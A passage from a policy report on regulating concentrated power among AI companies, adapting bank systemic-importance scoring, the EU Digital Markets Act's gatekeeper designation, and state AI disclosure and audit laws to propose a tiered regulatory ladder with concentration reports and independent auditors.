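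An AI company could similarly let short leases on computing capacity lapse before the reporting date and renew them afterwards, although it could not do this with data centres it owns. Averaging monthly readings would prevent most of this. Narrow bands are harder to copy, because a duty to serve rivals is all-or-nothing, whereas a charge can rise in small steps.

### Whether the surcharge made banks smaller

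Window dressing shows that banks pay attention to the score, but it is much less clear that the surcharge has made any of them permanently smaller. The total exposures of the Basel Committee's sample rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, though the sample's membership and exchange rates also changed. Since 2020, the assets of the eight US G-SIBs have grown faster than their earlier trend, a change that began with the pandemic and the government's response to it. These totals don't show how large the banks would have become without a surcharge.

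The American figures also show that a bank's score depends heavily on what regulators compare it with. American G-SIBs calculate two scores and hold the larger of the two resulting capital surcharges. The first score follows the international method, which is based on the bank's shares of global totals. The second multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients and replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term market borrowing. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined score fell by 3 per cent on the first method and rose by 18 per cent on the second.

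The Federal Reserve attributes most of that difference to the fixed coefficients, which do not adjust for inflation or economic growth. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* calculates that the size score of a bank with a constant share of the global market would have risen by 29 per cent under the fixed method. The proposal would divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for GDP growth.

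The size of the surcharges is in dispute. According to *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, an article on Risk.net, the proposal would cut surcharge capital by 10 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent if the Federal Reserve only updated the old formula. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argues that requirements should rise. In AI regulation too, a technical adjustment to a formula could considerably weaken the requirements on firms without anyone voting to change the tiers. The law should therefore require regulators to publish the effect of each adjustment on every firm's tier before they make it.

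### Scoring an AI company

Suppose a regulator scores Firm A, the invented company from the previous section, as if it were a bank. This time the figures are shares of a total instead of marks out of 100. Firm A has 25 per cent of AI computing capacity, 40 per cent of users, 35 per cent of business revenue, 10 per cent of government supply and 30 per cent of frontier capability. Its score is

(25 + 40 + 35 + 10 + 30) / 5 = 28 per cent, or 2,800 points.

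Capability can't be added up across companies the way computing capacity and revenue can, so Firm A's share of it has to be calculated differently. The regulator could take the ten most capable models on the market and give Firm A 30 per cent if it built three of them.

On the bank scale, 2,800 points would put Firm A in bucket 27, with a surcharge of 25.5 per cent. The cutoff would be just as unsuitable, because a company with 6.5 per cent of computing capacity and no other AI business would score 650 / 5 = 130 points and count as systemically important. Every large AI company would be on the list, and most would be many buckets above JPMorgan.

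The bank cutoff is low because banking has many large firms. If 75 banks shared all activity equally, each would score 10,000 / 75 ≈ 133, so the cutoff of 130 is close to the sample average. A regulator might keep the AI cutoff in the same proportion to the average. With ten companies in the sample, the average would be 1,000 points and Firm A would score 2.8 times that. On the bank scale, this is about 2.8 × 130 = 364 points, which would place Firm A in bucket 3 with BNP Paribas.

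This conversion fails as the industry becomes more concentrated. If mergers left three equal companies, each would have 3,333 points, which would also be the average, so none would stand out. A ladder of responses to concentrated power has to respond more strongly as the number of companies falls. Its thresholds should therefore be absolute shares, based on what a company with that share could do to customers and governments that resisted it. For example, a scale that started at 1,000 points, with bands 1,000 points wide, would put Firm A in the second band.

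The cap on substitutability should not carry over. It lowers the scores of the banks that customers would find hardest to replace, and being hard to replace is central to power. A company with 90 per cent of computing capacity and nothing else would score 1,800, well below Firm A, although nobody could train a large model without its cooperation. A cap of 500 on that indicator would reduce its score to 100. The rule from the previous section is better because it lets one very high indicator trigger a response.

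Accurate shares also require a complete count of the total. If a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity belonged to companies that reported nothing, Firm A's 25 per cent of the known total would be 20 per cent of the actual total. Bank regulators largely avoid this problem because the rules require every bank with more than €200 billion of exposures to publish its indicators. An AI regulator in one country could not compel foreign companies to report, so it would have to estimate their capacity, perhaps from chip sales.

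A share-based score also fails to reflect the growth of the whole industry. Suppose AI revenue rose from 1 to 10 per cent of the economy while Firm A kept its 35 per cent share. Its score would not change, but its revenue would rise from 0.35 to 3.5 per cent of the economy, and its influence over governments would probably grow too. To correct for this, a regulator could adapt the American rule by calculating one score relative to the industry and another relative to the economy, then assigning the tier by whichever is higher.

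Firm A's score also has no equivalent of the interconnectedness category. Soyantar (2025), in *The Rise of Tech Companies and Global Financial Stability Risks*, argues that contracts and shareholdings now tie chip makers, cloud companies and AI laboratories together so tightly that trouble at one could spread to the others. Her article is an investment banker's opinion piece about financial contagion. But the same ties matter for power, because a company that supplies a rival's chips and owns some of its shares may influence that rival without gaining market share. The regulator should at least record such stakes.

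### "Systemically important" technology firms

Several scholars have proposed extending the banking label to technology companies. Soyantar traces the idea to Carl Öhman and Nikita Aggarwal, who wrote in 2020 of "Systemically Important Technological Institutions". In her summary, they argue that the data and networks these companies control could cause crises of confidence similar to bank runs. In 2023, M.P. Ram Mohan and Sai Muralidhar compared Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google with banks that are too big to fail, and argued that the companies need similar arrangements for an orderly failure.

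Both proposals, like Mehta's scheme for AI laboratories, deal with failure, whereas power concentration is usually most serious when a company is doing well. The two problems overlap, because a government that cannot let a company fail has little bargaining power over it. Similarly, the Basel Committee notes that banks may take more risks and gain an unfair advantage over competitors if everyone expects the state to rescue them. A score based on the damage from failure would therefore pick out many of the same companies as a score based on power.

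Preventing a company's failure and limiting its power can call for opposite remedies. A regulator worried about failure wants the company to be as robust as possible. For a regulator worried about power, that robustness may be part of the problem, because a company with large reserves can survive a price war that ruins its smaller rivals. Existing law also offers little to build on. American regulators can designate financial companies other than banks as systemically important, but the insurer MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation.

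### What could replace capital

Requiring banks to hold more capital helps them absorb losses that could otherwise bring them down. The requirement is also easy to enforce, since a G-SIB that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses. But more shareholders' money would not make an AI company's customers less dependent on its models and chips, so a surcharge for AI would have to take another form.

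The simplest substitute is a levy that rises with the company's score. Like the bank surcharge, it would make each step up the scale more expensive. If Firm A earned $100 billion a year from AI, a levy of 2 per cent would cost it $2 billion. Firm A would probably give up a contract worth $500 million a year to stay below the threshold, but not one worth $10 billion. A levy therefore discourages only the less lucrative growth, and the more lucrative kind may matter most for power. It also gives the government a financial interest in the company's success, which could make ministers reluctant to move the company up to a heavier tier.

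Reserved computing capacity would do more to reduce the company's power itself. The company would set aside part of its capacity for universities, public agencies and other users chosen by a public body. If Firm A gave up a tenth of its capacity, its share of the world total would fall from 25 to 22.5 per cent and its score from 2,800 to 2,750. This small reduction would be real only if Firm A could not withdraw the capacity or decide who used it. The measure could also deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce, because a ministry that builds its services on Firm A's free chips may find it hard to leave. Requiring the reserved capacity to run software that also works on other companies' chips would limit this risk.

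A resolution plan is closest to what banks already do. G-SIBs must write plans, often called living wills, that explain how the authorities could wind them up or divide them without causing a panic, and supervisors regularly review them. Firm A's plan would list which public services and businesses depended on each of its products, who else could run its models, and how long a transfer would take. This proposal best fits Ram Mohan and Muralidhar's argument, and it mainly protects against failure.

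The plan would also help limit Firm A's power in ways that a levy would not. Customers that know how to leave can more easily refuse unfavourable terms, and a regulator would gain evidence on government dependence, which is hard to collect, as discussed in the previous section. If a court later considered separating Firm A's cloud business from its models, the plan would describe where the two could be divided. This would give Firm A a reason to describe its businesses as inseparable, so outside engineers should test the plan by moving some services to another provider.

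## Designating a firm: the EU Digital Markets Act

Banks move through a series of buckets as their scores rise. For large digital platforms, the EU uses a simpler system, a list of firms that must follow stricter rules than everyone else. These firms are called gatekeepers because other businesses depend on their services to reach customers, and the formal decision to list a firm is called designation. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a firm, what the firm must then do, and how the penalties grow if it doesn't. The Act is probably the closest thing in force to a response ladder for technology companies, but a firm's power determines only whether it is listed. After that, escalation depends on whether the firm breaks the rules.

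### The numerical test

A gatekeeper has to meet three requirements. The Act sets numerical thresholds for each, and the Commission presumes that a firm meeting every threshold also meets the requirements.

| Requirement | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one; the same service in at least three member states |
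| An important gateway between businesses and users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position | The same user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

The turnover and market value thresholds apply to the whole corporate group, while the user thresholds apply to a single service. That service must belong to one of ten categories of "core platform service", which include search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The gatekeeper's main duties apply only to the services that the Commission lists in its decision, so Microsoft has these duties for Windows and LinkedIn but, so far, not for its cloud services.

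The firm checks its own figures against the thresholds and, once it meets them, has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission must then designate the firm within 45 working days of receiving complete information, and cannot decline on the grounds that it has other priorities or thinks the firm harmless. The trigger is therefore nearly automatic, although the Commission still has to adopt a decision and the firm may contest it.

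Suppose Firm A is worth €100 billion, and its AI assistant had 60 million monthly users and 12,000 business users across the EU throughout 2024, 2025 and 2026. The firm would meet the three-year requirement at the end of 2026 and have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2027. Designation would follow in about May, and the duties would begin six months later, in November. Even if everyone met their deadlines, the duties would begin almost four years after the start of 2024, the first year that counted.

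Most of that delay comes from the three-year requirement. It prevents firms from being designated based on a single good year, but it would be far too slow for the disclosure tier of a graduated response to AI power concentration.

The counting rules are harder to manipulate than the year-end figures that banks report. The number of monthly users is averaged over most of the financial year. A firm may leave out a month with an unforeseen peak or drop, but not one affected by a yearly event. A firm with 48 million users for eleven months would have to fall below 12 million in December to bring its twelve-month average under 45 million. The Act also bars firms from splitting up a service to stay under the thresholds.

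Self-notification works only if firms don't gain by staying silent. A firm that fails to notify, or supplies misleading figures, risks a fine of up to 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and the Commission can still designate it using the information available. These measures help prevent the "null compliance" that Bommasani and colleagues warn about.

Firms can also leave the list. The Commission reviews each designation at least every three years, and the duties continue during the review. In April 2025 it removed Facebook Marketplace. The service's business users had fallen below 10,000, partly because Meta had acted against commercial selling there, so a firm can apparently leave a tier by turning away some of its customers.

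### Contesting the presumption

The numbers create a rebuttable presumption: the Commission must conclude that the firm is a gatekeeper unless the firm proves otherwise. The firm can argue that, exceptionally, its service is not an important gateway or its position is not entrenched. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can reject them within the same 45 working days. If they do, the Commission may open an investigation, which it should try to finish within five months.

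Some firms have persuaded the Commission not to designate services that met the numerical thresholds. In September 2023 it left Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's browser off the first list. After further investigation it also left off Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, among others. Bing had more than 45 million users in the EU, but only a small share of a search market that Google dominates.

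ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, challenged its designation, arguing that its market value came mainly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta, not an entrenched incumbent. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. It accepted that ByteDance's worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, could reflect the company's financial capacity and its potential to make money from those users. It also found that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook or Instagram, despite larger companies launching rival video services. ByteDance had to start complying in March 2024, while the case was pending.

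AI companies would surely make the challenger argument too, since most have a larger rival. After the ByteDance ruling, they would also have to explain why fast growth had not already given them a secure position. The value test may matter even more for AI laboratories, because it includes the fair market value of companies not listed on a stock exchange. A laboratory whose investors expect enormous future profits could meet the threshold with little European revenue.

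### Designation without the numbers

The Commission must also designate a firm that misses one or more of the numerical thresholds but still meets all three requirements. To judge whether a firm meets them, officials examine its size, its users, its advantages in data, how hard it is to switch to a competitor, and whether it owns several stages of the supply chain. They also consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. The Commission should aim to give its preliminary findings within six months and finish within twelve.

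The European Commission designated Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, in April 2024 even though it failed the Act's numerical test. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users, and the test requires a firm to meet every threshold. A rule that averaged the measures would have covered it.

The Commission can also impose lighter duties on a firm that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will in the near future. It chooses from a short list, and may impose only the duties necessary to stop the firm from entrenching itself by unfair means. The list includes letting users take their data elsewhere and letting businesses offer different prices on other platforms, but not the restriction on combining personal data from different services.

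This is the closest the Act comes to having a lower tier, and it would suit a fast-growing AI company. But the Commission doesn't appear to have used it yet. It requires officials to predict that a firm will become entrenched, and a firm can dispute a prediction more easily than a count of its users. Setting a lower threshold for the lighter duties would avoid much of that argument.

### The case of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

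The most important test of designating firms below the numerical thresholds concerns the infrastructure on which much AI runs. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent computing capacity to other organisations. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), a press release of 25 June, announced the provisional view that both should become gatekeepers, although neither meets the thresholds.

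The Commission found that AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU, that their capacity and investment seem to have far outpaced their competitors', and that customers appear to face high costs if they leave. It also called the companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor" in how customers choose a cloud service. AI is increasing demand for computing, and AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems.

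AWS has 30 per cent of the European market and Azure 25 per cent, according to Commission data cited in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Services of that size could still fail the Act's test of importance, probably because of how the European Union counts cloud users. End users are those who use the cloud service itself at least once a month in return for some form of payment. Business users are those that provide cloud services of their own on its infrastructure. A bank that runs its app on Azure may add only one user to Azure's total even if it has ten million customers, because customers who check their balances in the app are dealing with the bank rather than Microsoft and probably aren't counted.

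An AI company that sells its models to other businesses would benefit from the same gap. If Firm A supplied 500 banks and hospitals that served 200 million people, a count of direct customers would record only 500. User numbers work for services that people use directly, but infrastructure needs a different indicator, such as share of capacity or revenue. A threshold of 20 per cent of the European market would have covered both AWS and Azure without an investigation into how important they were.

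Designating firms through an investigation has taken time. The preliminary findings came after about seven months, and by 4 December 2026 the Commission had still not announced a final decision, which it had aimed to reach within twelve months, by 18 November. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, published on 30 November, cites two people with direct knowledge who expected designation within weeks. If the decision came in mid-December, the duties would begin in June 2027, nineteen months after the investigation opened.

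Amazon objects that the European cloud market is already competitive and that the EU Data Act requires providers to make their cloud services work together. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud, which CNA ranks third worldwide with a 14 per cent share, behind AWS with 28 per cent and Azure with 21 per cent.

Amazon's point about overlapping rules is reasonable, but it concerns which duties the company should have, not whether customers depend on it. Microsoft's complaint points to a weakness in deciding case by case. Google's smaller share does not make Azure less important, but without a published threshold nobody can tell whether a company with a 14 per cent share is safe from designation or likely to be designated next.

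It is also unclear whether the Act's duties would do much to reduce a cloud provider's power. The Commission opened a third investigation on the same day to find out, with a report due within 18 months, by May 2027. According to CNA's sources, AWS and Azure will face new conditions in addition to the existing duties. The designers of an AI ladder could avoid some of this improvisation by writing separate duties for chips, cloud services, models and consumer products before designating any firm.

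### AI services and the 2026 review

The Act requires the Commission to evaluate it every three years. The first evaluation, the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), appeared in April and counted seven gatekeepers with a total of 23 designated services. The seven are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Neither is Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because chips are not among the Act's ten categories of service.

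The European Commission decided not to propose any amendment, reasoning that the duties had applied for only two years and that the Act already contains tools for dealing with new technology. Its *DMA Review*, a page of questions and answers about the evaluation, confirms that the criteria for designation will stay as they are.

AI can still come under the Act in two ways. If a gatekeeper builds an AI tool into a designated service, such as a search engine, the existing duties cover it. The Commission is also considering whether to designate some separate AI services as virtual assistants. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An AI agent that books flights through an airline's website fits this definition quite well, but a chatbot that only answers questions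 may not.

A chatbot that fits the definition of a virtual assistant could still fall below the user thresholds. For virtual assistants, business users are the developers who offer an application for the assistant or make an existing one accessible through it. An assistant with 100 million European users and 3,000 such developers would fall short of the required 10,000, and the Commission would have to investigate, as it did with cloud services. Adding a category for AI models would take longer, because the Commission would first have to carry out a market investigation, with up to 18 months to report, and then propose an amendment to the EU's legislators.

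The decision to leave the criteria alone looks premature. Within two months of the review, the Commission preliminarily concluded that two services belonged on the list although they did not meet the numerical thresholds. The alternative route to designation seems to have worked as intended so far, as the Commission would argue, but it requires a long investigation of each firm. That suits a few stable companies better than an industry in which new suppliers can become important within a year.

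### Britain and Germany investigate first

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity only after an investigation, which should take up to nine months. The authority must find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. No numerical threshold creates a presumption that a firm qualifies, and the turnover test, of £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, only excludes smaller firms. The authority then writes requirements for each designated firm instead of applying a standard list.

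The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant, which the authority said it would keep under review. Setting the scope separately for each firm lets a regulator make such distinctions, but the scope may need to change when people start using an assistant in place of a search engine.

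Germany's version, Section 19a of its competition act, applies to the whole firm. Since 2021 the Federal Cartel Office has been able to declare that a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets", after considering factors such as its financial strength, its access to data and its role in other firms' access to customers. The declaration allows the office to prohibit particular practices in a further decision, but imposes no duties by itself.

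The office has made this declaration about Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The Microsoft declaration took about 18 months, but it covers the entire company, so the office can examine Microsoft's cloud or AI business without designating it separately. This avoids the main weakness of the EU's service-by-service list. Numerical presumptions are still quicker where a suitable number exists, and they give companies less room to lobby officials over whether to begin.

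### Duties, fines and Article 18

Once the Commission has designated a service, the gatekeeper has six months to comply. Among other things, it may not combine users' personal data across services without consent or stop businesses from offering lower prices elsewhere. It must also tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector. The penalties follow a sequence much like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

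| Step | What leads to it | Time limit or target for the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Specification decision, stating how to comply | The Commission opens proceedings, sometimes at the firm's request | 6 months |
| Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | A breach of the duties | 12 months (target) |
| Fine of up to 20% | The same or a similar breach, for the same service, within 8 years | 12 months (target) |
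| Structural remedies or a temporary ban on acquisitions | Systematic breaches | 12 months, extendable by 6 |

A firm that ignores a decision can also face daily payments of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

Enforcement starts with regular dialogue with gatekeepers, which the Commission describes as its main method. By April 2026 it had opened four specification proceedings and completed two. The other two, on Android and Google's search data, were still under way. It had also opened seven investigations into possible breaches. One ended without a penalty after Apple changed how it lets users choose their browser and other default settings.

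Two investigations led to fines in April 2025, of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Each fine was about 0.15 per cent of the company's annual revenue, against a maximum of 10 per cent. Apple had restricted app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had given Facebook and Instagram users a choice between paying a subscription and letting it combine their data for advertising. The breaches were the first under a new law and had lasted only about a year, which may partly explain why the fines were so low. Even so, fines of this size are unlikely to deter a company that earns more by delaying compliance.

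The remaining four investigations were still open at the time of the review. One of them, against Alphabet, had opened in March 2024, more than two years earlier, although the Commission is supposed to aim to finish within twelve months. The case against Meta opened on the same day and took 13 months to reach a decision. Meta then took another nine months to give users a new option to see less personalised advertisements based on less of their data.

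The duties can still have a considerable effect once firms obey them. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the review, reports that more than 45 per cent of users at some gatekeepers refuse to have their data combined, and that up to 90 per cent refuse on some consent screens.

Article 18 allows the heaviest remedies. If the Commission finds a gatekeeper in breach three times within eight years, for any of its services, the law treats the breaches as systematic. The Commission must also show that the firm has kept, strengthened or extended its position. It can then order any proportionate and necessary structural or behavioural remedy, or temporarily ban the firm from buying companies in the affected services.

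By April 2026 Apple and Meta had one adverse decision each, so neither was close to the three that Article 18 requires. If the Commission brought three cases one after another and met every target, they would take three years, and the Article 18 investigation would add a fourth. The Commission could run several cases at once, but its record so far does not suggest that it would finish much sooner.

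Article 18 would also not apply to a gatekeeper that obeyed every rule while its market share rose from 40 to 90 per cent. That may be acceptable in a law about fair treatment, since such a firm has presumably treated its customers and competitors as the law requires, but a ladder meant to limit power must cover this case.

### What it costs

Some gatekeepers told the Commission during the review that the Act creates high costs for them and for others, and even that the EU should abolish or substantially change it. Apple has held back some new iPhone features from European users, blaming the Act's requirements that its products work with those of other companies. An AI company could respond to a heavier tier similarly, by withholding its best model only from the country that imposed the duties.

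The European Commission replies that legislators considered the costs when they passed the Act, that these costs fall on a few very large companies, and that they should decline as firms design new products with the rules in mind. It argues that pursuing the same changes through individual competition cases would have cost more and taken much longer. Separate national laws could have left firms facing up to 27 sets of duties. The Commission accepts that users face more choice screens and some less convenient services, but expects most of this inconvenience to be temporary.

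The Commission reports several benefits: more than 40 companies have built services on the new rights to transfer data, alternative app stores have opened on Apple's devices, and smaller browsers have gained users. These are real changes, but the Commission was judging a law that it proposed and enforces, and its review does not quantify the total costs or benefits. Its strongest argument is the comparison with competition cases, which often last for years and each bind only the firm concerned. Its claim that costs will fall is still a prediction. Under an AI ladder, an outside body could test such a claim by recording, from the first year, what firms spend on compliance and which products they delay.

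## The lowest tier: disclosure and audits

Gatekeeper designation imposes a long list of duties all at once. The lowest tier would require much less of AI firms, which would only have to report figures about their position and have someone else check them. Several laws already require AI developers to disclose information once they pass a numerical threshold, and Illinois will soon require audits too. But these laws focus on how dangerous a developer's models are, which reveals little about how much power the developer has.

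### The thresholds that already exist

| Rule | What switches it on | Main duty | Start | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | Duties August 2025; Commission enforcement August 2026 | Developer, Commission |
| California, SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents | January 2026 | Developer, emergency services office, attorney general |
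| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same documents, plus a statement of ownership | January 2027 | Developer, new office in the financial services department, attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same documents and ownership statement, plus a yearly independent audit | Most duties January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Developer, private auditor, emergency management agency, attorney general |
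| Digital Markets Act, Article 15 | Gatekeeper designation | Submit an audited description of how the firm profiles consumers | Six months after designation, then yearly | Gatekeeper, its auditor, Commission |
| White House Accord | Signature (voluntary) | Work with an external auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026 | Company, its auditor, a board committee |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. One of the criteria is the model's reach, which the AI Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting business users comes close to measuring dependence, but designation leads only to safety duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has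 been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

The American states set their computing threshold ten times higher and reserve most duties for developers that also pass the revenue threshold. In California, a developer that passes only the computing threshold publishes a shorter report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York copied California's requirements for frameworks and reports exactly, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

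Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the law's obligations, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits it to the section on safety frameworks and reports. The ownership statement is in a different section, so no auditor has to check it.

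Congress might replace the state rules before the first Illinois audit. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes yearly independent audits under a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Khan (2026) warns that the override could take effect years before the federal standards and auditors are ready.

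The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. It calls for an external auditor, internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, and an independent board committee to receive the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and testing method.

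### What the existing rules leave out

The three state laws focus on "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could become the only supplier of AI to every ministry in a country and would not have to mention this in its safety reports. New York and Illinois also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity.

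Their ownership statements are more relevant to power concentration. The New York rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. The threshold for a publicly traded developer is 50 per cent, so a chip maker with 30 per cent of a listed AI laboratory would not appear. The statement also leaves out the developer's own stakes in other companies.

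A fixed computing threshold is also a weak indicator of concentration. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but those 200 models could come from fifty companies or from three.

Article 15 of the Digital Markets Act is the only rule in the table that applies to a firm because of its market position. That is the right trigger for graduated responses to power concentration, but the audited report the article requires describes only how the gatekeeper profiles consumers.

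### What a concentration report would contain

A report on power would need different contents. The table below lists six proposed items, based on the indicators discussed earlier and on the ways a company can gain influence without gaining market share.

| Item | What the firm would file | What the public would see | What only the regulator would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Monthly averages of chips owned, rented from others, rented to others and on order, in one common unit | Totals | Sites, prices, delivery dates |
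| Customers and suppliers | The ten largest of each, with their share of sales or purchases, contract end dates and exclusivity terms | The combined share of the ten | Names and terms |
| Cross-shareholdings | Stakes of 5 per cent or more between the firm and other AI, chip or cloud companies, with voting rights and board seats | Everything | Deals still under negotiation |
| Government contracts | One line per agency, including sales through contractors: function, value, end date, time needed to switch supplier | Everything except classified work | Classified contracts, for staff with security clearance |
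| Unreleased models in internal use | Date of first use, tasks, computing used, results on outside tests | The estimated lead over released models, after a delay | Test results and tasks |
| Control of instructions | Roles that can change a model's standing instructions or training, approvals needed, a log of changes | Roles and number of approvals | Names, the log, security instructions |

Suppose Firm A, the invented company from earlier sections, owns 2 million of the world's 8 million AI chips. It rents 600,000 of them to a rival laboratory and rents 200,000 from a cloud provider. It owns 25 per cent of the total but controls

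(2,000,000 − 600,000 + 200,000) / 8,000,000 = 20 per cent.

If a company owns 2 million chips and has ordered a million more, and the world total will reach 10 million next year, it is on course to own 30 per cent of them. The regulator would learn this before the new chips arrived.

When both parties to a lease report it, an auditor can compare their entries. Firm A's 600,000 chips should also appear in the rival laboratory's report as rented capacity. Firm A could hide the lease only if the laboratory hid it too, and the laboratory would usually have little reason to help. The auditor can't make this comparison if the other company is outside the regulator's reach.

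The last and least familiar item in the table concerns the standing instructions that developers give their models, which most users never see. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions, which it said had bypassed its review process. An executive who can make such a change alone can influence millions of conversations. An auditor could test the controls by asking an employee to attempt a harmless change without approval.

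Some of this information has to stay confidential. The location of a data centre could help an attacker, and competitors that could see each other's prices and orders might coordinate instead of competing. The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's law (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction and keep the removed text for five years.

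OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would allow similar redactions to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan objects that these categories are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She recommends fixed contents for each report, an official to settle disputes about redactions, and a complete version sent to the regulator in confidence. A concentration report would need all of these, because a missing figure could determine a firm's tier. The law could also specify in advance which figures are public, as the table does, to reduce disputes about redactions.

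### Who appoints and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Evidence from other industries suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 per cent. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them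 a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

That experiment changed several things together, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. The bond market gives a cleaner comparison. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

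Neither case closely matches AI. A bond rating is a judgement about the future, whereas a second auditor can check the number of chips in a building. Leniency is probably a greater risk in the parts of a concentration report that require judgement, such as how long an agency would need to replace a supplier.

The regulator should therefore appoint the auditor, change auditors every few years and pay them from a levy on the firms. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws, so they would only need to extend that charge to cover auditors.

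Khan suggests going further and using government assessors. Private assessors are useful when there are too many audits for officials, but she counts only about five frontier laboratories. Government assessors would not depend on the laboratories for future work, but the government would have to compete with the laboratories' salaries to recruit them. A government that relies on a company's AI, or hopes to use it against its opponents, may also not want an accurate report. Private auditors appointed by an independent regulator therefore seem the better default, with officials repeating a sample of their checks.

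### Access, and what follows a bad report

The Illinois General Assembly gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may insist that auditors read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make sense for model files, which a thief could use, but less so for leases and share registers, because an auditor who cannot keep copies may be unable to defend a disputed finding later. A concentration audit would also need the right to question customers and suppliers, who are the other parties to the developer's contracts.

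Under the Illinois Act, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act guarantees these offices only a redacted version, even if they ask for the report. This would be a serious flaw in a ladder of interventions, because the regulator could not use any figure that was redacted.

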